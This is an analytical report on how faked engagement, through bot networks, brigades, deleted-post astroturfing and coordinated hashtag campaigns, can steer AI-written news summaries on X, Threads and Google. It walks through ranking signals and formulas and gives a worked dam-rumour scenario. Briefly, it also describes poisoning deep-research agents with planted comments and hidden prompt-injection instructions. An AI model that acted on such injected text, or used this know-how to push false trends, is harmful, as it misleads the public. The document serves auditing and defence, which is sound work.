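# Manipulating real-time engagement signals to steer AI-generated news summaries

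## How AI news summaries use popularity, and who tries to distort it

An AI news summary is a short account of current events written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model works from posts, threads and web pages that a search has just found. Together, the search and the model form a summarizer. Some social networks run a summarizer beside their trending list, an automatic list of topics whose activity is rising unusually fast. Chatbots and search engines produce similar summaries when users ask what is going on.

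No summarizer can read everything, and many use popularity to choose what to read. Platforms record the likes, votes, shares, replies, clicks, and views that each item gets. These records become engagement signals when a system uses them to rank or select items. Popular items gain salience, meaning that the system gives them more weight when it chooses what to retrieve and what to include in the summary. People who fake popularity exploit the fact that an item can be salient without being true or important.

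The audience for news from AI chatbots is still small. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people surveyed worldwide used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Many more people see AI summaries without asking for them. Threads, Meta's rival to X, shows AI-written summaries of its trending topics, and Social Media Today reports that the feature has spread from the United States to Japan, Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil.

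### From post to summary in five steps

A summary of trending news starts when software detects a topic. On X, formerly Twitter, the software splits posts into phrases such as names and places and excludes posts from accounts it rates as not credible, such as new ones with few followers. It then counts each phrase over several lengths of time and scores the counts, according to X's *Trends Recommendations*. Threads chooses topics by how many posts they have and how many people engaged with those posts, according to Instagram's launch announcement, *Introducing Trending Now on Threads* (2024). Staff then check the chosen topics for rule-breaking and misleading themes. Popularity at this step determines whether a summary will exist. A chatbot skips the step when the user's question supplies the topic.

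In the next step, retrieval, the model behind Grok, X's chatbot, runs its own searches. xAI's developer documentation, *X Search*, lists searches by keyword, meaning and user, plus a function that fetches a post with its replies. The model chooses which of these to use and how often. When hundreds of accounts repeat a phrase, these searches have more posts to find, and when the model fetches a thread, it also retrieves the replies a crowd has posted there.

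Then the system ranks what it found, because the model will read only part of it. Grok's keyword search sorts by "Top" or "Latest". X's *Search result FAQs* explain that, for people searching the site, "Top" is based partly on popularity, such as reposts and replies. The model's version presumably works the same way. "Latest" puts the newest posts first, with only general filters, such as those against spam accounts. Switching to "Latest" therefore stops likes from affecting the order, but whoever posts most in the last few minutes still fills the top of the page.

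The fourth step is writing the summary. Elon Musk, who owns X, told the newsletter Big Technology in an email that Grok sometimes looks through tens of thousands of posts for one story (*Elon Musk’s Plan For AI News*). Popularity can affect the summary in two ways. Some systems may give the model like counts along with the text. Even without those counts, twenty posts making the same claim can look like twenty confirmations. How much this affects a given model should be measured rather than assumed from its design.

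Finally, readers see the summary, usually with a warning. In 2024, the warning on X read "Grok can make mistakes, verify its outputs" (quoted in Geek News Central, 2024). A topic that got onto X's trend list by fraud can then collect real clicks, and X trains its trend rankings on the clicks that trends receive. Readers who see an alarming summary also post about it, which adds real engagement even when fake engagement produced the summary.

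### Why anyone counts popularity in the first place

There is a good case for using popularity to find news. In 2010 Twitter described its trends as a way to find the "most breaking" news, and it set the list to favor topics whose volume had jumped over topics that were merely big. X still works on that principle. When a building catches fire, the people across the street post before the fire brigade issues a statement and long before a newspaper publishes a story. A burst of posts about smoke from one district usually means there is smoke there. Counting posts takes almost no computation and doesn't require understanding them. It also works within minutes, whereas a summarizer that waited for better evidence would have nothing to offer when readers most want news. Speed matters to those readers, and 39% of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that AI is faster than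 their other ways of getting it.

A count of posts is good evidence only if the posts come from different people who each noticed something independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator represent at most one witness, but they raise the count as much as a thousand independent witnesses would.

Even genuine popularity can mislead, because people share jokes and guesses as readily as facts. Columbia Journalism Review noted that X's summaries of trending topics, which Grok based on popular posts, have promoted false stories. Fortune (2024) reported one example, a made-up headline about an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. Google has been more cautious. For some queries about breaking news, it shows links to original reporting instead of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

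### Three ways to steer a summary

Someone who wants to change what a summarizer writes can fake engagement on an existing item, plant new text in sources the summarizer draws on, or hide instructions to the model inside a page. A defender has to look for each in a different place, so the common habit of calling all three "poisoning" the AI is unhelpful.

Faked engagement changes how many people seem to care about an item without changing its text. The evidence of fraud is therefore in the accounts and the timing of their activity, not in the wording of the post.

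Planted text influences AI summaries through its content. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied AI agents that run many web searches and write a report. For many everyday topics, the agents kept returning to the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads. In a simulation that altered search results before they reached the agent, without changing the live web, adding a sentence to one such page was often enough to get an invented product or restaurant into the report. Earlier research on "corpus poisoning" mostly assumed that the attacker could insert documents into a closed database. Generative engine optimization, a marketing trade that has grown up around chatbots, mostly involves writing one's own pages so that AI systems will cite them. Because the agents keep returning to the same public threads,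 an attacker doesn't need to break into a database or get a new page noticed.

A page may also contain hidden instructions that the model takes for a command, so that it drops the user's request and does something else. Unlike faked popularity, this attack can work through a single page that nobody has ever liked, provided the model reads it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a filter against such malicious instructions in e-mails or search results.

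Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify attacks similarly in their survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*. They class fake sharing and reposting as an attack on a claim's social setting, planted documents as an attack on the evidence, and injected commands as an attack on the model's input. The survey mainly covers software that judges whether claims are true, so these categories fit news summaries only loosely.

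From here on, this report covers faked engagement, and planted text only where the two are used together. They are easy to combine because votes decide a comment's position on many forums, and Zhang and his co-authors note that a planted comment's position on a page may affect whether an agent takes it in.

### Fake crowds and real ones

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or whether they act independently. The phrase comes from Meta, whose *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines it more narrowly. False identities must be central to the operation, and the operators must use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An earlier version of the policy had a separate term, "inauthentic engagement", for networks that deliver fake engagement in quantity to deceive people about how popular something is. The current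 version no longer uses the term, but Meta still reduces the reach of people and Pages that artificially boost their views or engagement. Meta applies these rules to conduct rather than content, so a network of fake accounts breaks them even if the statement it promotes is true.

In brigading, a group descends together on a thread or post to vote, reply or report. The members are often real people using their own accounts, so a search for fake profiles won't find them. Brigading misleads by making it look as if the thread's regular readers have changed their minds. A bot network is a set of many accounts under common control, run wholly or partly by software. Bots need not deceive anyone. For example, a weather service might run fifty labelled accounts that post storm warnings for fifty towns. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour doesn't require bots, since paid staff with several phones each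 can manage it by hand.

None of these is the same as an open campaign by real supporters. Suppose a nurses' union asks its members to post about staffing levels at noon under one hashtag. The burst of posts with repeated wording would trigger a crude detector, but the nurses are real, each posts once, and the union's appeal is public. A summary that reported a campaign by nurses would be correct. Most cases can be classified by asking whether the accounts are who they appear to be and whether they are hiding the fact that they act together. Other cases remain ambiguous. If the union supplied the text and asked members to keep quiet about where it came from, real people would be posting, but their posts would falsely appear spontaneous. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020), writing as Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive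 behaviour, and six years of enforcement have not removed them.

Meta has traced coordinated inauthentic networks to 81 countries and found targets in at least 135. Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation it follows, has split from one high-volume effort into several smaller ones after years of countermeasures. Influence operations now outsource work to freelancers and to contractors in other countries. Money is a motive as often as politics. For example, one network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages used AI-generated posts to attract engagement and find victims for gift-card fraud.

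Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it believes someone was probably storing until they were old enough to be useful. A filter that screens out new accounts won't catch them once they have aged. These figures show that fake crowds are plentiful and for hire, but not that the operators were targeting AI summaries. Most of the activity Meta describes was aimed at people.

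### The dam rumour

In a hypothetical case, four hundred accounts under common control start posting that a dam near a city has cracked, and they like, share and answer one another's posts. The claim is false, but there is no official statement yet when a resident asks an AI summarizer about the dam. Researchers call this a data void, a query for which so little reliable material exists that whatever people have posted dominates the results.

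For the rumour to reach readers through a summary, five things have to happen:

1. Someone fakes the popularity.
2. The platform counts it.
3. Retrieval returns the item to the model.
4. The model repeats the claim.
5. Nobody corrects it in time.

A rumour's chance of getting through is the chance that the first link holds, multiplied by the chance that each later link holds given that the earlier ones did. If each of the five links held half the time, about 3% of attempts would succeed (0.5 to the fifth power). These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a dramatic result for a single link, such as a model that repeats most of what it reads, can overstate the danger. A low success rate is still limited reassurance, because an operator who tried fifty unrelated rumours at those odds would have about a four in five chance of getting at least one through.

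The best recent evidence on the fourth link is fairly encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, wrote two questions about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots and the main search engines. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. The summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories for which they appeared, but Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

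The dam rumour is a harder test than any of those because accurate information may not be available in the first half hour. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in the experiment, and some had been around for months. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and a data void is the extreme case.

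The fifth link depends on timing and on what readers do, and few readers check the source. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source. A caveat helps less if it comes late in the text. In one of NPR's examples, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and included doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph. If the summary were about a dam, a correction an hour later would fix the text but would not help people who had already read it and got into their cars.

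## Finding where engagement enters a summary

An operator can read its own code to see whether its summarizer counts likes, but this is rarely enough, because most summarizers get their material from a search service and inherit whatever engagement signals that service uses. Clicks may therefore affect a company's summaries even if the company has never stored any click data. *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion on remedies in the antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, reports that Google has partnered with Meta to supply search results for Meta's AI models, and that Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on how Bing orders its results.

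The signals are easiest to trace backwards, from a finished answer to the posts or pages the model read, then to the search that returned them, and then to whatever put them near the top of the results. Eventually the public documentation runs out, and the remaining steps have to be inferred.

### Google's record of clicks

Google's public guide to its ranking systems omits Navboost, one of the most important. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, described it at the antitrust trial in 2023, and Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* summarizes the testimony. Navboost stores the past 13 months of clicks for each query, separated by location and device. Google uses it, along with perhaps a hundred other signals, to cut tens of thousands of matching pages down to a few hundred.

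Navboost's data is part of a larger log called Glue. For each query, Glue records the text, the user's location and device, everything Google showed on the results page, and what the user did there, including clicks, hovers and time spent. Another trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), lists clicks as one of three fundamental signals of relevance, along with links and the words on the page. The click signal reflects how long people stayed on a page before going back to the results. Kim also mentioned a popularity signal that uses data from Google's Chrome browser, but the signal's name is blacked out.

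Navboost can't help a page that nobody has clicked, so it is a poor tool for pushing a new rumour on a familiar subject, which has to compete with pages that have collected clicks for a year. This protection against new rumours probably disappears in a data void. If nobody has ever searched for cracks in this particular dam, no page has a click history for that query, and Google has to rely on its other signals.

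### What reaches Gemini

Google's Gemini models read search results before answering questions about current events, a practice called grounding. The results come from FastSearch, which the court described as faster than Google's main search because it retrieves fewer documents, though it produces somewhat lower-quality results. FastSearch ranks pages with signals from RankEmbed, an AI model that matches queries to pages by meaning, so it can find relevant pages that lack the user's exact words. Google trained RankEmbed on part of 70 days of search logs, including clicks, and on scores from human raters.

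The record shows that clicks influence what Gemini reads, but the documented route is slow. A trained model like RankEmbed changes only when Google retrains it, so fake clicks shouldn't alter its rankings the same afternoon. The clicks of 400 accounts would also be a tiny share of the logs. This is a fairly safe inference from how such models work.

Google also has much faster click data. A 2021 document describes Instant Glue, which collects the same kinds of interactions as Glue, but only from the last 24 hours and with a delay of about ten minutes. A 2018 slide shows Google using Instant Glue in arranging the features on its results page. For queries that called for fresh results, the same system moved stale features down and Top Stories up. Both documents predate AI Overviews, and neither connects Instant Glue to text written by a model.

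According to testimony, AI Overviews use a language model to condense the search results returned for a query, but the opinion doesn't establish which results those are. If they are Google's fully ranked results, Navboost helped choose them, and Instant Glue may have helped too. If they come from FastSearch, clicks may have affected them only through RankEmbed's training. The opinion also doesn't show that a burst of live clicks has ever changed an AI answer.

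Whether clicks train the models that write the summaries is a separate question. The court found that Google doesn't use click data in the first stage of training Gemini, and it called the evidence that Google uses it in later stages "sparse". The plaintiffs showed that "Search data" helps train a model that formats AI Overviews, but not what that data was or how much it mattered. The case was about competition, and nobody in it had much reason to ask whether a crowd could steer an answer, so the gaps in the record are weak evidence either way.

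Companies that buy grounding from Google get it through Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service. Vertex AI provides information from the search results but not the ranked list, so customers can't see the order of the results or the reasons for it.

### Stories on X

X's Stories feature summarizes posts about a news event. When X launched it for paying users in 2024, the company said the summaries would rely on posts and "not third-party news articles", according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk's X to summarize news events using Grok AI*. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* pointed out that commenters can misrepresent the news and that others can manipulate them on purpose. Users can also paste long passages of an article into a post, so article text can still reach the summaries.

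Developers can now see more of what goes into a story. *Search News*, part of the documentation for X's programming interface, defines a story as "AI generated" and lists its contents, including a headline, a summary and the ID numbers of a cluster of posts. X published a sample story about a fall in the shares of the data-centre company Nebius in November 2025, with ten posts in its cluster. Each ID encodes the time of posting, and the ten IDs show that users wrote all the posts within about 25 minutes. This is a single example, and the ten may be a selection from a longer list, but a coordinated group can easily keep up its activity for 25 minutes.

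The sample summary ends by reporting that X users see the fall as a chance to buy. A sentence like this describes users' opinions, so fake accounts can make it false without inventing anything about the company.

X hasn't documented how it picks the posts in a cluster or whether likes play any part. An auditor can investigate by comparing the author and engagement of each post in the cluster with those of posts on the same topic that X left out. This works best if the auditor saves stories as they appear, because X lets developers search back only a week by default and 30 days at most.

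### How Grok's searches count likes

Grok can sort posts by "Top", and X has published the formula that its own site search uses for that order:

score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

Health reflects things like spam reports, blocks and rule-breaking. Relevance covers how well the post matches the query, the post's age and its author's network. Engagement seems to dominate based on the numbers, but we can't be sure because X doesn't give the scales of the three scores. If relevance ran from 0 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 1, relevance would matter more.

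In the engagement score, likes, replies, reposts and quotes each have a weight of 1, so a one-tap like counts as much as a written reply. Opening a photo has a weight of 0.5, and lingering on a post 0.1. Another input is whether the post's topic is trending, so a group that gets a phrase onto the trending list may benefit again in search. The system ranks about 500 posts and returns 50. X's page is undated, and xAI doesn't say whether Grok's "Top" uses exactly the same formula.

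Likes can also be used to filter posts out of a search. According to xAI, Grok's keyword search accepts X's advanced search operators, and X documents one that sets a minimum number of likes (min_faves on the website, min_likes in the programming interface). This implies that Grok can exclude every post below a threshold it sets. How often it does so is not public.

In the first half hour of the dam rumour, requiring a minimum number of likes could do more damage than the sort order. Suppose Grok searches for posts about the dam with at least 100 likes. A rumour post with 400 fake likes would pass the filter, but the water company's denial, posted five minutes ago and liked by 12 people, would never reach the model. Sorting by "Latest" would not help, because the filter would still exclude the denial.

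Developers who build on Grok can limit its searches to up to 20 named accounts, or exclude up to 20. A list containing the water company, the fire brigade and the city would give a summarizer of local emergencies only partial protection, because xAI applies the list to keyword searches and searches by meaning, but not when Grok fetches a whole thread. If 400 accounts replied to the water company's denial by calling it a lie, their replies would get past the list whenever Grok opened that thread.

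Each search or fetch appears in the output under the name of the function Grok called, so the developer can check a log to see whether engagement entered the summary through a thread. The accompanying post count is less useful as a measure of evidence, because it counts a post twice if two searches return it, and a total of 44 posts may represent far fewer people.

### X's published code covers a different system

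X's first release of ranking code in 2026 came on 20 January, with a promise from Elon Musk to repeat it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In July Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matches what X runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August X added the weights, which had been missing. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it.

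The code ranks the For You feed, the stream of recommended posts that users see when they open X. The description that X (2026) published with the May release covers only that feed, not Stories or Grok's searches. An auditor who used the feed's weights to work out what Grok reads would be badly wrong. A reply between two people who follow each other was recently worth about 28 likes in the feed, while a reply and a like count equally in the published formula for "Top".

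The weights also change often. Mick, an X user who reads every release with the help of an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December 2026 that a like was worth 0.708 points, while the "not interested" button had gone from −43.2 points in August to −55.72. X multiplies these points by its prediction of how likely people are to take each action, so a thousand fake likes don't simply add 708 points. X has also begun labelling posts that push people to reply, and its code describes a rule that stops counting predicted replies for those posts. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

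As of early December 2026, outsiders can read most of the feed's ranking rules, but they have only an undated help page for search and no published rule for how posts are chosen for a story. The feed still matters indirectly because it determines which posts real people see, and some of those people will write the posts that Grok later finds.

### Reddit's old formula

Reddit published its code until 2017, including the formula for its "hot" ranking:

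hot = sign(s) × log10(max(|s|, 1)) + t / 45,000

Here s is upvotes minus downvotes, and t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed date in 2005. Newer posts have a larger t, so an older post needs a higher s to rank equally.

Because of the logarithm, the first votes raise the score much more than later ones. Ten net votes add 1 to the score, as much as t adds in 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. A post with ten net votes therefore ranks level with a post that has one vote and is 12.5 hours newer. Four hundred net votes add 2.6, equivalent to about 32.5 hours, and the first ten votes account for more than a third of that.

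The same 400 votes would hardly move a post that already had 4,000 genuine votes. They would lift it about as much as if it had been posted half an hour later. Downvotes work the same way in reverse, which makes new posts easy to bury. Twenty downvotes take a post from +10 to −10 and lower it as much as 25 hours of aging. On most days, that would remove an accurate correction from view.

Reddit ranked posts this way in the past and may not still do so. It is also unclear how much any Reddit ranking matters to a summarizer that finds threads through Google, since Google then decides which thread comes first. But many ranking systems dampen large counts in a similar way, and an operator who finds a logarithm in its own code should calculate how much the first ten votes raise an item's rank.

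### Why obscure terms are the easiest to push

The simplest way for a trending list to detect a jump in volume is a burst score:

burst = (count − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is the usual number of posts in a period, and the standard deviation measures how much that number normally varies. X describes its scoring only as "statistical algorithms", so the formula is an illustration.

Suppose people usually mention the dam 20 times an hour, with a standard deviation of 5. If the 400 accounts post once each on top of the usual 20, the score is (420 − 20) / 5 = 80. If they instead post about the national football team, which usually gets 10,000 mentions an hour with a standard deviation of 1,500, the score is 400 / 1,500, or about 0.27, which no detector would flag. If the list admitted any topic scoring above 4, the dam would need just over 20 extra posts to get on it and the football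 team just over 6,000.

The difference comes from the denominator. The number of posts mentioning a common term varies a great deal because of matches, scandals and television programmes, while the number mentioning a rarely used term varies by only a few. Worse, the obscure terms that are easiest to push are often data voids.

X also looks for trends within particular countries, topics and interests, which makes manipulation easier still because a group has to stand out only against that smaller conversation. The obvious remedy is a minimum volume of posts, and X applies a form of this by offering no trend list for places that produce too few posts. Requiring 1,000 posts before a term can trend would stop the 400 accounts if each posted only once or twice, but it would also delay news of a real crack in a dam that few people live near. Counting distinct accounts instead of posts would at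 least stop one account from adding to the total repeatedly.

Likes have no direct part in this step, because X detects trends from the text of posts and facts about the accounts that wrote them, such as age and location. Each post adds one to the count however many likes it has, so 400 posts with no likes add 400 times as much as one post with 400 likes. A defender who watches only for fake likes will miss the posts that create the trend.

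Google's *Explore the searches that are Trending now* includes queries that have recently surged in interest and also relate to a news story. The news-story condition requires some evidence beyond the search count, which makes the list harder to manipulate with volume alone.

### Do summaries feed the signals they read?

If a summary sends people to the posts it used, they may add likes and comments, and this may make the posts more prominent next time. The best evidence on the first half of this loop comes from *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). The researchers used a Google rule that lets AI Overviews draw on ordinary Reddit communities but not on those marked "Not Safe for Work", although both kinds appear in normal search results. They followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared the two groups before and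 after AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024.

Daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the excluded ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The study found no clear effect on the number of new posts. Small and mid-sized communities gained the most in relative terms. The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities where people exchange opinions and experiences as in those where they look up facts. That extra gain largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

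The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Anything else that reduced activity in the excluded communities would look like a gain for the rest. The result is also an average over all topics, and the effect may differ for breaking news.

This study did not test whether the extra comments made Google more likely to use a thread again, which is the second half of the loop. Google's own evidence makes it plausible. According to an internal document quoted by the court, a page linked from an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would as an ordinary result. Glue logs what people do with every feature on the results page, so those clicks probably enter the record that Google's ranking uses. If so, being cited once makes a page slightly more likely to be cited again.

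An effect of this size wouldn't cause a runaway feedback loop by itself. Under Reddit's old formula, 12% more votes raised a post's rank as much as being posted about 37 minutes later. The risk is greater in small communities, which gained most from AI Overviews and where a few votes have the most effect. X has one documented feedback loop, in which clicks on trends train the models that rank them. An operator can check for a loop in its own system by comparing a post's engagement before and after a summary cites it. It should then not count the later engagement as new evidence for the claim.

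### A tracing table

The table lists the signals roughly in order of how quickly someone could exploit them. The last column separates what the companies or the court record have documented from what is inference.

| Signal | Where it acts | Time window | Who can fake it | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a thread | Grok reads them when it fetches the thread | Whatever is there at that moment | Anyone allowed to reply | Documented |
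| Number of posts using a term | X's trending list, which can decide whether a summary exists | Several durations, lengths unpublished | A group whose accounts pass X's filters for new and little-followed accounts | Documented, except the formula |
| Minimum likes | Removes posts from Grok's search results | Total at the time of the search | A bot network or a seller of likes | Grok can use it; how often is unknown |
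| Likes, replies, reposts and quotes | "Top" order in X search | X keeps an index of the last 7 to 10 days and a full one | A bot network or a brigade | Documented for the website, inferred for Grok |
| Posts in a story's cluster | The text of an X story | About 25 minutes in one sample | A group posting at the same time | Posts documented, selection rule unpublished |
| Recent clicks (Instant Glue) | Arrangement of Google's results page | Last 24 hours, with about 10 minutes' delay | Whoever can produce a burst of searches and clicks | Documented up to 2021; no evidence that it changes AI answers |
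| Surge in searches | Google's "Trending now" list | Recent, length unpublished | Many searchers, if a related news story exists | Documented; any effect on AI answers is inferred |
| Reddit votes | "Hot" ranking | Ten votes offset 12.5 hours of age | A brigade or a bot network | Old formula only |
| Predicted engagement | X's For You feed, and so what people post about next | Continuous | A group able to shift X's predictions | Code largely public; effect on summaries inferred |
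| Clicks in training logs | RankEmbed, then FastSearch, then Gemini | 70 days of logs, applied at retraining | Only someone with traffic on a very large scale | Documented |
| Stored clicks (Navboost) | Google's main search ranking | 13 months | Someone able to keep up false searches and clicks for a long time | Documented for search, inferred for AI Overviews |

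## Recognising manufactured trends, votes and replies

A like count or a trending list shows how much activity there was, but not who produced it. To recognise false popularity, an auditor needs to know when each account acted, what it wrote, what it did on other days and what it deleted. Outsiders have seldom had that much data, but they had a good deal of it for Twitter until 2023, which is why fake trends are by far the best-measured kind of false popularity. Fake votes are harder to count because platforms don't publish who voted, and there are no good figures for accounts run by language models.

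### Trends built from deleted posts

To find out how people faked trends in Turkey, researchers opened a Twitter account and gave its password to a website that promised free followers. They chose that site because fake trends had been advertising it. Over the next six months the account posted 563 times about keywords that were about to trend, and the posts soon vanished.

*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) explains how operators manufactured trends on Twitter. Astroturfing means faking a grassroots movement, and this kind was "ephemeral" because the posts didn't last. Hundreds of accounts under one operator's control each posted the keyword once, within a few minutes, and then deleted the post. Twitter refreshed its trending list every five minutes and counted posts without checking whether they still existed. In 1,166 of 1,650 cases, the keyword reached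 the list only after the operator had deleted every post the researchers could see.

The posts were strings of random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". Deleting them hid the operation from the public and from the owners of hijacked accounts. It also left the trend's results page almost empty, so the paying customer could fill it with their own posts.

By the time a summarizer searches for the trending keyword, the fake posts are gone, and it retrieves the customer's posts along with real users' reactions. Every source listed under the summary could be a genuine account, and an auditor who checked only those sources would find nothing wrong.

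Several academic papers have mistaken a manufactured trend for a spontaneous public outburst. In September 2018, fake posts pushed #SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") onto Turkey's trending list. Real users then argued about it, and the press covered it. The fake posts no longer existed by the time researchers collected the discussion, so the researchers could not see them.

The fake trends typically reached the trending list about five minutes after the posting, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends, and nearly all of them entered in the top ten. Some accounts also attached false locations to their posts. The 384 of these accounts that used more than one location appeared to travel an average of 24,582 km in a week.

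Examining the accounts individually was less useful. Of the 1,031 the researchers examined, 486 wrote original, grammatical posts and chatted with other users. Most of these probably belonged to real people who had partly lost control of them. The researchers reached 13 owners, who either hadn't known or felt unable to do anything about it. Some accounts supported the opposition in their visible posts and the government in their deleted ones.

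The operators were evidently selling a service. Of 6,566 fake keywords from 2019, about a third were advertisements, mostly for betting sites, and only an eighth were political. One group of accounts promoted the governing party and its main rival 80 times each. Finding the same accounts behind unrelated trends, or behind both sides of an argument, gives an auditor better evidence of manipulation than any single profile could.

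### What the percentages are shares of

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the researchers found 19,485 fake keywords and 108,682 accounts that promoted them. Their percentages are easy to misquote. The Next Web (2021), for example, reported that the attacks made up at least 47% of local trends in Turkey, but that figure applies only to the top five trends.

| Trending list | Share that was fake | Period |
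|---|---|---|
| Turkey, top 5 | 47.5% | June to September 2019 |
| Turkey, top 10 | 26.7% | June to September 2019 |
| Turkey, top 50 | 6.6% | June 2015 to September 2019 |
| World, top 10 | 19.7% | June to September 2019 |
| World, top 5 | 13.7% | June to September 2019 |

The 2019 figures are daily averages that count distinct keywords, so they don't measure how long the fake trends stayed on the list or how many people saw them. The summer of 2019 was also unusual because Istanbul was rerunning its mayoral election. Four days before that vote, the fake share of Turkey's top five trends peaked at 68.4%.

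Turkish operators took about a fifth of the places in the global top ten, but that doesn't mean a fifth of the trends in France or Japan were fake. The researchers' software recognised only the Turkish gibberish, and they couldn't confirm any similar attacks in other countries.

All these figures are minimums. The researchers worked from a 1% sample of tweets and needed at least four suspicious posts in it to detect an attack, which corresponds to about 400 posts among all tweets. If the 400 accounts in the dam rumour had posted once each, that would have been roughly the smallest attack they could detect. Their estimate that about 95% of attacks succeeded is probably too high, because they would have missed small attacks that failed.

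### What happened after 2019

In *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, Elmas (2023) followed the operation for several more years, by which time the count had reached about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts. The fake share of Turkey's daily top five trends fell to 21% in 2020, rose to 30% for most of 2021, dropped to 10% in March 2022 and returned to 20% by that November. In early April 2023, a month before a national election, it varied between a weekend low of 9% and a high of 35%.

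Twitter removed or disabled the accounts in bulk six or seven times (the paper gives both numbers), and each time the operators brought in others. Many of the replacements were old. Among the accounts that were still online, 65% were more than a year old when they joined their first attack, and only 14% joined one within three months of being created. Meta's discovery of 575,000 dormant accounts suggests that keeping a reserve is now common. Frequent use didn't expose accounts, since about 40% had disappeared whether the researchers had caught them in one attack or in more than twenty.

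Most of the accounts also looked abandoned. About 87% kept attacking for at least a month after their last visible post, so an auditor who ignored accounts that seemed inactive would have missed most of the network.

In February 2023, 200 of these accounts posted a slogan accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter, all within the same minute. The slogan trended first in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

The researchers had told Twitter about the flaw in July 2019 and again in June 2020. It is unclear whether X has fixed it since. These studies depended on free access to Twitter's data, which the company ended in 2023, so there seems to be no comparable count for any later date. The old percentages shouldn't be taken to describe X in 2026, but they do show that a major platform can list fake trends for years after learning how people make them.

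### Trends made by volunteers

In India, people produced much the same result with real accounts and no deletions. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined more than 600 public WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party before the 2019 general election. They found calls to action for 75 hashtags. Each call gave a hashtag, a starting time and a link to a document of ready-made tweets, 60 on average.

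One campaign praising the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was due to start at 9 a.m. on 19 March. By 9:05, 68 users had posted almost 500 of its prepared tweets. By 9:30, its hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, and it kept trending until 5 p.m. The hashtag finished the day with 46,000 tweets, but only 416 people had used the prepared text.

The average campaign was smaller still, with 141 people pasting prepared tweets, though others may have joined in with tweets they wrote themselves. Of the 75 hashtags, 69 reached the national list, and news outlets then picked up 32 of them.

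There is no fixed number of accounts that a defender can treat as harmless. Most hashtags needed about 5,000 tweets in half an hour to trend, including retweets and any conversation around them. Four hundred accounts posting once each would have fallen far short, yet 200 were enough to top the Turkish list. Twitter never published its criteria, but the timing and topic may explain the difference, since the Turkish posts were packed into a single minute and burst scores vary with the topic.

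Repeated wording revealed the Indian campaigns. In all 75, more than 20% of the original tweets were copies of one another. Almost none of the hashtags for India's 50 largest cities, which the researchers used for comparison, exceeded 20%. A wider search of hashtags the same people had used found 1,131 above 20%, 624 of them above 35%.

Jakesch and colleagues found no sign that anyone was paid. Most participants joined only one or two campaigns, which isn't how hired staff or bots behave. But 16 of the 50 most active participants said they were members of the BJP's social media department, and more than half of the campaigns also ran through Modi's official app. The rival Congress party's groups used similar methods.

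These campaigns resemble the ambiguous version of the nurses' union example, in which the union supplies the text. The BJP's organisers asked people to alter the wording slightly. A summary could accurately have reported an organised push by BJP supporters, but not a wave of enthusiasm across India.

### What a single vote can do

Researchers can't usually see who voted for a post, so they have studied votes by casting some themselves. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) did this on a news-sharing site they weren't allowed to name. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an extra upvote, an extra downvote or no extra vote. Because the assignment was random, differences in comment quality couldn't explain any difference in the results.

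After one fake upvote, the next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect overall. Some people followed them, but others voted the comment back up. Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the fake upvotes attracted a friendlier set of voters and also seemed to change how people voted.

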